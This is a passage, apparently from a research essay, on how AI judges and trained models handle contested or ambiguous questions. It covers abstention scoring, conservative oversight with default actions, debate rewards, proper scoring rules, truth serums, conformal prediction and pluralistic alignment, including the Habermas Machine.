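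*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. OpenAI's o4-mini scored slightly higher for accuracy than GPT-5-mini, but it answered nearly every question and was wrong more than three-quarters of the time. GPT-5-mini made far fewer errors because it often abstained. Four stronger models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, showed the same conflict between raising accuracy and reducing errors. When a model answered each question twice and abstained if its answers disagreed, it made fewer errors but also got fewer answers right, so it would have scored lower on an accuracy leaderboard.

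Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model how the test will score errors. If an error costs *L* points, a right answer earns 1 and abstaining earns 0, the model should answer only if its chance of being right is above

*L* / (1 + *L*)

With an error penalty of 3, a model should answer only when it is more than 75 per cent confident. Giving 0.75 points for abstaining and nothing for errors sets the same threshold, and is equivalent to Chow's rule with a loss of 0.25 for abstaining. If the question states the scoring, a model can guess unless guessing would lower its expected score. GPT-5-mini became more accurate than o4-mini under such instructions, presumably because it stopped abstaining unnecessarily.

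The argument applies to judges too. A developer who selects judge models by their accuracy on gold labels will favor those that pick a side. Credit for "I don't know" would help on determinate questions, but it would also teach a judge to give that answer about viruses. A better test would include open questions and give full marks only for the right kind of reply. Checking whether two answers agree wouldn't be enough to find those questions, because a model can answer consistently on a contested matter, as Claude 3.5 Haiku did when it judged moral debates.

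### When someone has to act

Sometimes a decision can't wait for an answer. A protocol can prepare for this by naming a default action in advance. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, describe a system in which an AI agent always has a baseline action available, such as deferring to someone or doing nothing. Several overseers, which may be weaker models, score each action the agent proposes. The system then chooses the action *x* with the highest value of

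*U*(*x*) − *λ* × Σ |*q*ᵢ(*x*) − *q*ᵢ(baseline)|

where *U* is the agent's own score, *q*ᵢ is the score from overseer *i*, and *λ* sets how cautious the system is. Suppose an action scores 10, the baseline scores 4, and the overseers' scores for the two differ by a total of 5. With *λ* at 1, the action wins by 5 to 4. With *λ* at 1.2, the two are level, and the baseline wins all ties. The system raises *λ* after a bad outcome and lowers it after a good one.

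The overseers don't have to agree about what the agent should do, which is useful when the question is open. But somebody has to define what counts as a bad outcome, and people may dispute that too. A rule of inaction can also favour one side of a dilemma, as when refusing to operate on one patient leaves four others paralysed.

Defaults are less troublesome when the question has an answer but time ran out before anyone could establish it. In Zhang, Foster and Sedoc's protocol, a person checks details of a model's claim until enough checks have passed, and rejects the claim if the rounds run out first. Suppose a conference schedule has to meet 20 requirements and fails one of them. Each randomly chosen check has a 1 in 20 chance of finding the conflict, so it takes 59 checks to bring the chance of missing it below 5 per cent. An organiser who has time for only 30 checks is right not to rely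 on the schedule yet. The record should show that nobody has verified the schedule, because "rejected" alone would suggest that someone had found a conflict.

For contested questions, it is usually better to find out who has the right to decide. The person who found $100 can choose between a kitten and doughnuts, and nobody else's preference matters much. A patient can refuse an operation whatever a debate concludes. A court can rule on whether toy cars are allowed in the park without showing that its ruling was the only reasonable one. Hospitals, courts and companies often have rules about who decides, even when people disagree about what to decide. A debate can still help whoever decides by setting out the arguments, as long as the decision is recorded as theirs.

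### Contested items in training

Developers who train a model on a judge's verdicts also have to decide what to do with contested questions. Dropping them avoids rewarding one side's values, but the model will still face such questions after training and may answer them as firmly as it learned to answer everything else. Dropping every question that people disagree about would also remove hard questions that do have answers.

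Another idea is to give both answers the same reward. If yes and no are the only possible answers, this has the same effect as dropping the question. GRPO, the training method that Tsvilodub and colleagues used, has the model answer each question several times and reinforces answers whose reward is above the group's average. If yes and no both earn 0.5, every answer's reward equals the average, so the model learns nothing from the question.

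Rewarding each answer by its share of support has a worse effect, although it sounds fairer. Suppose 60 per cent of people say yes, so yes earns 0.6 and no earns 0.4. If the model says yes five times and no three times, its average reward is 0.525. Training reinforces yes, which earns more than the average, and discourages no, which earns less. This continues as long as the model gives both answers, so the model ends up saying yes every time, even though 40 per cent of people say no.

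Rewarding two opposing answers equally is more useful when the model can also give a third kind of reply. A developer could give 0.5 for either one-sided answer and 1 for an accurate account of the disagreement, so that the model learns to describe the disagreement instead of picking a side. But if the developer mislabels a question as contested when it has a determinate answer that many people get wrong, the model will learn to call a settled matter contested.

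In debate training, giving both debaters a reward of 0.5 whatever they say would leave them no reason to be truthful. The developer could instead start from equal shares and transfer part of the reward when one debater exposes a false statement by the other, so that the honest debater gets, for example, 0.7 and the other gets 0.3. The rewards still add up to 1, and the debaters compete over facts that the judge can check rather than over the judge's values.

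## Reporting uncertainty instead of a verdict

A judge who can't defend a verdict could report a probability, but readers can't tell from the number alone what the judge is uncertain about. If a debate about whether caffeine improves learning ends with a report of "50 per cent", the judge could mean any of four things.

| Kind of report | In full | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Credence in a fact | There is a 50 per cent chance that caffeine raises students' exam results. | Run a large trial |
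| Forecast of people's answers | Half of education researchers would say that caffeine improves learning. | Survey the researchers |
| Set of acceptable answers | Yes and no are both acceptable answers. | Ask informed people which answers they accept |
| Conditional answer | If learning means exam results, yes. If it means long-term memory, no. | Run a trial for each meaning, and ask whether the question allows both |

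A single number hides the most information when the judge has averaged over different readings of the question. Suppose the judge is 90 per cent sure that caffeine raises exam results, 90 per cent sure that it does nothing for long-term memory, and thinks the asker is equally likely to have meant either. The probability of yes is then 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5. The judge is confident about both effects, but a reader who sees "50 per cent" will probably conclude that the research is inconclusive.

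Credences and forecasts are also easy to confuse. Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, describe an item that 60 per cent of annotators labelled one way and 40 per cent the other. A model that predicts the majority label with complete confidence has no calibration error here, because the majority label counts as correct. But the same prediction, treated as a forecast of what people would say, overstates the majority label's share by 40 percentage points.

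### Why a probability needs an outcome

A scoring rule is proper if judges get their best expected score by reporting what they really believe. The Brier score is a common example. It equals

(*r* − *o*)²

where *r* is the reported probability, and *o* is 1 if the claim turns out to be true and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Suppose a judge believes there is a 70 per cent chance that caffeine raises exam results.

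| Reported probability | Score if it does | Score if it doesn't | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 70% | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.21 |
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.25 |
| 100% | 0 | 1 | 0.30 |

If the judge's real belief is *p*, the expected score is (*r* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*). The judge controls only the first term, which is zero when the report matches the belief. The logarithmic rule that Michael and colleagues used for their judges has the same property, but plain accuracy does not. Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025) point out in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* that accuracy rewards a judge for naming a winner whenever its confidence is above 50 per cent.

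The Brier score can't be computed without the outcome, *o*. A trial could supply it for a claim about exam results, but not for "caffeine improves learning" until someone defines learning. Even the estimator in prover-estimator debate is rewarded by comparison with the human oracle's answer. A developer could set *o* to 0.5 for every open question, but a report of 50 per cent would then get a perfect score whether the judge had recognised that the question was open or knew nothing about it.

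### Annotators' answers as the outcome

A randomly chosen annotator's answer can stand in for the missing outcome. Suppose 60 per cent of annotators say yes and 40 per cent say no. The table compares the score against the majority label, yes, with the expected score against one randomly chosen annotator.

| Reported probability of yes | Score against the majority label | Expected score against a random annotator |
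|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 60% | 0.16 | 0.24 |
| 100% | 0 | 0.40 |

A judge scored against the majority label does best by reporting complete confidence, while one scored against a randomly chosen annotator does best by reporting 60 per cent. Even that report scores 0.24 on average, because nobody can predict which annotator will be chosen. On a question where all annotators agree, the best report scores 0. A developer who compares judges on different sets of questions should subtract this unavoidable part of the score, or the judge with more divisive questions will look worse.

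Adjusting a model to match majority labels can make it worse at forecasting individual annotators' labels. Tao, Luo and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this in *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth*, using artificial data in which the labels for one group of items were split 70–30. They applied temperature scaling, a standard correction that makes all of a model's probabilities more or less extreme. The average gap between the model's confidence and its rate of agreement with the majority label fell from 3.25 to 1.11 per cent, but the gap between its confidence and its rate of agreement with randomly drawn annotators rose from 6.26 to 9.64 per cent.

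Correcting the model can take as little as one annotation per item. When Tao and colleagues chose that annotation at random, the model did as well as when they used every annotation, because individual answers average out over many items. Their best method reduced the gap by 55 to 87 per cent compared with temperature scaling on four datasets, including ChaosNLI, though two of the four had simulated annotations. A developer who wants good forecasts mainly has to keep the individual labels instead of discarding them after the vote.

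Tao and colleagues call the randomly drawn answer the "true label", which is misleading for many questions. If 40 per cent of people miscount the primes between 0 and 10, the best forecast is a 60 per cent chance that a person will answer four, but the probability that four is correct is 100 per cent. When the question is whether to paralyse one patient to save four, the "true label" is one person's opinion.

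### Rewarding honest opinions

A forecast of people's opinions can only be checked if people report them honestly, and pay such as QuALITY's bonus for matching the majority may discourage this. Bayesian truth serum, a method that Prelec proposed in 2004, is meant to reward honesty when there is no answer key. Each rater gives an answer and also predicts what share of the other raters will give each answer. The rater then receives two scores. The prediction score is higher the closer the predicted shares are to the actual ones. The information score is

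log₂(*x*/*y*)

where *x* is the share of raters who gave the same answer as this rater, and *y* is the average share that raters predicted for it (a geometric mean). An answer therefore earns points if it is more common than people expected. *On The Truthfulness of 'Surprisingly Likely' Responses of Large Language Models* (2023) traces several later methods to this "surprisingly common" principle.

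The method works if people treat their own opinion as evidence about what others think. Suppose everyone knows that a large group is split 70–30 over whether to operate on the one patient, but nobody knows which side is larger. Someone who would operate therefore thinks there is a 70 per cent chance that most of the group would too, and predicts that 58 per cent will say yes (0.7 × 70 + 0.3 × 30 = 58). Someone who wouldn't operate predicts that 42 per cent will say yes.

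If yes is the larger side, 70 per cent of people say yes, compared with an average prediction of about 53 per cent. Each yes then earns 0.41 points and each no loses 0.63. If no is the larger side, these scores are reversed. A person who would operate therefore expects 0.7 × 0.41 − 0.3 × 0.63, or about 0.10 points, for saying yes, and about −0.31 for saying no. Someone who wouldn't operate expects about 0.10 points for saying no.

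This argument assumes a large group of raters who start with the same beliefs about how opinions might be spread, update those beliefs correctly, and expect everyone else to be honest. *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026) notes that honesty is still the best strategy in a finite group if it is large enough, but that the necessary size depends on the raters' beliefs, which the organiser doesn't know. The method can fail with three raters, and many annotation projects use only three to five per item.

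*Peer Truth Serum* (2017) disputes another assumption behind this and related methods, that raters who observe the same thing will end up with the same beliefs about everyone else. According to the paper, there is no known situation where this is reasonable. It proposes a method that requires only that raters start with the same beliefs and that there is a limit on how those beliefs change. The assumption seems particularly doubtful on contested questions. Two people may both refuse to operate, one from religious conviction and the other from distrust of surgeons, and have quite different ideas about how common refusal is.

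Peer prediction, which Miller and co-authors introduced in 2005, rewards a rater when their answer helps predict someone else's. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026) adapts the idea to evaluating and training language models. Experts estimate how likely one participant's answer is, with and without knowing a second participant's answer. The more the second answer improves the prediction, the larger the second participant's reward. The paper proves that honesty is an equilibrium, meaning no participant gains by lying if the others are honest. But people may not behave as the theory predicts. According to the survey *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024), the only experimental results on the original peer prediction method were negative.

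When these methods work, they give the organiser honest opinions. Nineteenth-century physicists would presumably have reported their belief in the aether honestly, and a truth serum wouldn't have shown that they were wrong. The same goes for raters who honestly favour one side of a moral dilemma.

### Sets of answers with a guarantee

Conformal prediction returns a set of answers that comes with a guarantee. For a guarantee of 90 per cent, it works as follows.

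1. Collect questions whose labels are known, and record the probability that the model gave to each correct label.
2. Find the threshold below which roughly the lowest tenth of these probabilities fall. With 99 questions, it is the tenth-lowest probability.
3. For a new question, return every answer to which the model gives at least that probability.

If the threshold is 0.25 and the model assigns probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 to three possible answers, it returns the first two. The set will contain the correct label at least 90 per cent of the time, provided the new questions come from the same source as the old ones. This holds even for a poor model, though its sets will tend to be larger.

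When labels are chosen by vote, conformal prediction's coverage guarantee applies only to the winning label. In *Conformal prediction under ambiguous ground truth*, Stutz, Roy and colleagues (2023) examined a model that identifies skin conditions, on which dermatologists often disagree. They set the method to cover the voted label 72 per cent of the time. Coverage fell short by 10 per cent on average when measured against the dermatologists' own opinions instead.

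Stutz and colleagues replace each voted label with one drawn at random in proportion to the experts' opinions. With one draw per question, the original guarantee holds, but it now covers what an expert would say. Using several draws makes the result depend less on chance but lowers the guarantee they can prove from 90 to 80 per cent. In their experiments, coverage still stayed close to the target. Later work recovered the full guarantee in other ways. *E-Values Expand the Scope of Conformal Prediction* (2025) uses a different kind of statistical evidence, and *Monte Carlo conformal prediction for quantifying uncertainty in radio galaxy classification* (2026) keeps an answer if any of the draws supports it.

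None of these versions guarantees that the set includes every reasonable answer to a particular question, because they only guarantee average coverage across questions. Suppose experts agree unanimously on nine questions and split 60–40 on the tenth. A method that returns only the majority's answer to each question includes a randomly chosen expert's answer 96 per cent of the time, since (9 × 1 + 0.6)/10 = 0.96. It meets the 90 per cent target but omits the minority's answer to the tenth question.

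A conformal set also doesn't show why it contains more than one answer. A model might return both yes and no for whether Richard III murdered the princes because it can't determine which is right, and both for whether viruses are alive because biologists give both answers. The set includes any answer the model couldn't rule out, whereas each answer in the set of acceptable answers in the caffeine table was defensible.

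### How well models predict disagreement

Collecting many human answers to every question would be expensive, so it would help if a model could estimate how people would split. One approach uses the probabilities a model judge assigns to each possible score. If it assigns 50 per cent to a score of 3 and 50 per cent to a score of 8, perhaps people would be divided too.

Wang and colleagues found only a weak correlation between the spread of GPT-4o's judgments and the spread of human judgments on 961 pairs of chatbot responses from MT-Bench. The correlation was between 0.19 and 0.27, depending on the prompt, where 1 would be perfect. For Llama 3.1 8B, it ranged from −0.04 to 0.24. On another dataset, GPT-4o's correlation was 0.36 for ratings of correctness but about zero for verbosity. The weak results aren't surprising, since the models had no instructions to represent disagreement, but they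 rule out treating the spread of a model's judgments as a measure of how divided people are.

Asking the judge to write an explanation first made its judgments less spread out. When GPT-4o scored single MT-Bench responses, with scores rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the average standard deviation was 0.116 without an explanation and 0.041 with one. Wang and colleagues suggest that explaining commits the model to one line of reasoning, so its initial uncertainty is lost. Reading a long debate might have a similar effect on a model judge, though they didn't test this.

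Asking a model directly what share of people would say yes gives a better estimate of disagreement than asking it ten times for the most likely human label and counting the answers. Ni and colleagues compared the two methods and found that, on items that divided people, the direct question gave a closer estimate in 98 per cent of comparisons. Repeated answers were better at identifying the majority label, so a method that improves accuracy can make forecasts of disagreement worse.

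Ni and colleagues also tested whether training models to reason helps. They compared DeepSeek-R1 models, trained on problems with checkable answers, with ordinary chat models built on the same base models. The tasks were judging hate speech, emotions in online posts and the helpfulness of chatbot replies. On items where at least a third of annotators were in the minority, the reasoning models did better in only 18 per cent of 50 matched comparisons, while results on randomly chosen items were mixed. Asking the ordinary models to think step by step improved their estimates on the divisive items in 70 per cent of comparisons, so reasoning itself probably wasn't the problem.

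The researchers read a small sample of the models' reasoning, which suggests an explanation. In 85 per cent of those cases, the reasoning models concentrated on the annotation guidelines and assumed that everyone would apply them the same way, while the ordinary models considered people's different backgrounds. A model trained only on problems with one answer may expect annotators to agree on one.

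Both kinds of model made large errors on divisive pairs of chatbot replies. The ordinary models' estimates missed the true share by an average of 20 percentage points with step-by-step reasoning and 27 without it, and the reasoning models' estimates missed by 24. Every pair had a split between 50–50 and 67–33, so always answering 50 per cent would have missed by at most 17 points. A much smaller model trained on thousands of human labels missed by 9. Larger language models predicted the majority's answer better, but size helped less on the items where people disagreed.

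Newer work is slightly more favourable to reasoning. *Decoupling the Effect of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) measured seven reasoning models' answers to ChaosNLI items before and after they reasoned. In 19 of 21 combinations of model and dataset, the probabilities were closer to the human distribution after reasoning, usually by a small amount. This doesn't contradict the earlier study, which compared models with different training rather than the same model before and after reasoning.

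The researchers then gave each model the reasoning that other models had written. On one dataset, the reasoning text explained 99 per cent of the variation in how often a model's top answer matched the human majority. It explained only 9 per cent of the variation in how well the probabilities fitted the human distribution, while the choice of model explained 83 per cent. So the reasoning mostly determines which answer a model ranks first, and the model's prior leanings determine how much probability the other answers get.

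*CAREBench* (2026), a test of how models understand emotions, found that models were little better than chance at identifying where people disagree. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) found that, in studies with fairly reliable coders, 13 models agreed with a human coder less on texts that divided people (about 0.66 on average) than on clear texts (about 0.89). A low score on a text that divides people may reflect the text or the instructions more than the model. But the researchers needed human answers to identify the ambiguous texts, and an overseer would probably need at least a sample of such answers too.

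### Three kinds of pluralism

A model can also describe a disagreement in words instead of reporting a number or a set. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) defines three ways for a model to reflect different views. Each would produce a different reply to the question of whether to paralyse one patient to save four.

- Overton pluralism means giving every reasonable answer. The name comes from the Overton window, a term for the range of policies that the public finds acceptable. The model would set out the case for operating and the case for refusing.
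- Steerable pluralism means answering from a viewpoint that the user specifies. The model could say that someone who wants to minimise the number of people harmed would operate, while someone who thinks it wrong to use one person to rescue others would refuse.
- Distributional pluralism means giving each answer as often as a chosen population does. If 60 per cent of that population would operate, the model would say yes in 60 per cent of conversations and no in the rest.

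Overton pluralism corresponds roughly to a set of acceptable answers, steerable pluralism to a conditional answer, and distributional pluralism to a forecast. Distributional pluralism doesn't work as a report to one person unless the model states the percentages. If people split 60/40 on a question and the model only matches that split across its answers, six users in ten will get a plain yes, four will get a plain no, and none of them will learn that people disagree. Distributional pluralism is more useful for simulating a survey, which is one of the applications Sorensen and colleagues have in mind.

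Overton pluralism, in which an AI system presents the range of reasonable answers, could help people oversee AI even when a question has one correct answer, because a person who sees several answers may notice a problem that a single answer would hide. Earlier systems combined a general model with models trained on particular communities and summarised their replies. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) reports training one small model to cover the whole range, which would make these answers cheaper to produce.

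Steering is the easiest of the three to check on a contested question. People who hold a viewpoint can say whether the model has represented it fairly, and a question with no single correct answer may have one under a particular moral theory. But the protocol's designers have to choose which viewpoints to include, and broad ones such as "a religious person" encourage stereotypes.

### Statements that a group can endorse

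A mediator can look for a statement that people on both sides of a question would accept, whereas a debate is meant to settle which side is right. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) describes such a mediator, built at Google DeepMind and named the Habermas Machine after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Groups of about five people used it to discuss British policy questions, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16, without speaking to one another directly.

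1. Each person privately writes a short opinion.
2. A language model drafts many possible group statements.
3. A second model predicts how each person would rank the drafts, and a voting rule combines the predicted rankings to select the best ones.
4. The participants rank the selected statements themselves, and write criticisms of the winner.
5. The system drafts revised statements in the same way, and the participants rank these too.

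The essay *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation* attributes most of the system's success to the simulated election in step 3. The voting rule also prevents near-identical drafts from splitting the vote.

The experiments involved 5,734 people in the UK. Participants preferred the machine's statement to one from a human mediator 56 per cent of the time. The human mediators were other participants with some training and a bonus for winning, so the comparison doesn't show that the machine is better than a professional. Groups also moved closer to agreement. The majority's lead over the minority grew by about 8 percentage points on average, and in one set of groups the share with everyone on the same side rose from 22.8 to 38.6 per cent. Groups didn't change in this way when people only read and rated one another's opinions.

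The machine's statements reflected minority opinions as well as the majority's. On average, 29 per cent of a group held the minority position, and an analysis of the texts found that minority opinions had a weight of 0.29 in the first statements and 0.36 after the criticisms. People's own views still shifted towards the majority on average. In an online citizens' assembly of 200 people chosen to represent the UK population, support for reducing the number of people in prison rose from 60 to 75 per cent, but views on Brexit didn't change.

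These numbers measure endorsement, not correctness. Tessler and colleagues say that the system doesn't check facts, so ill-informed opinions can produce an ill-informed statement. A group could also endorse a sentence because its members read it differently. For instance, everyone might accept that surgeons should "respect every patient's life" while disagreeing about whether to operate.

Others object to seeking consensus at all. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) recounts Volpe's argument that the machine is based on a misreading of Habermas, who didn't think deliberation should aim at consensus. Tessler and colleagues reply that a group statement can describe a range of opinions, and that people may endorse it because it reports a "settled disagreement" fairly. This use fits contested questions best. Two people who disagree about the patient could both confirm that a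 statement gives their reasons accurately, which would be useful evidence about the report even if neither changed their mind.

### Objections to reporting disagreement

If 60 per cent of people would operate, it doesn't follow that operating is right, and Sorensen and colleagues acknowledge that matching a population's opinions means repeating its harmful ones in proportion to their popularity. But a forecast can describe what people would do without implying that it is right, and *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* (2026) accordingly classes distributional pluralism as a descriptive approach. Whatever the right decision is, a hospital that has to explain its decision can use the fact that 40 per cent of people would object. Readers may well take the larger number as a recommendation, though, so the report should give the reasons on each side as well as the count.

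Someone also has to choose whose opinions to count, and as with the juries for online comments, a different panel can give a different result. Sorensen and colleagues ask whose views a general-purpose chatbot should match, but don't offer an answer. Gold labels have the same problem, and a single judge's verdict reflects only that judge's opinion. A report can at least state whose opinions it includes, and it can avoid weighting groups against each other by giving separate figures for, say, surgeons and patients.

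The objection about false balance is harder to answer. If a report on whether vaccines cause autism gives one paragraph to each side, readers may think the evidence is evenly divided. Sorensen and colleagues suggest stating how much support or certainty each answer has, though they note that the models of the time struggled to do this. Support and certainty can also differ, since a false claim about vaccines may be popular. For a factual question, the report should therefore give a probability based on the evidence, and mention public opinion only if the asker wants to know it.

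This reply depends on recognising which questions are factual, and people who hold a fringe view will often say that the experts' confidence rests on values. The paper's definition of a reasonable answer doesn't settle such disputes. It includes answers with suggestive but inconclusive evidence and answers that "significant swaths of the population" would accept, so a widespread mistake could qualify through popularity alone. A protocol could require evidence for factual claims and use popular support only for value judgments, with a minimum of, say, 10 per cent. That would exclude most fringe moral views, but it would also have excluded some views that most people now accept, back when they had very few supporters.
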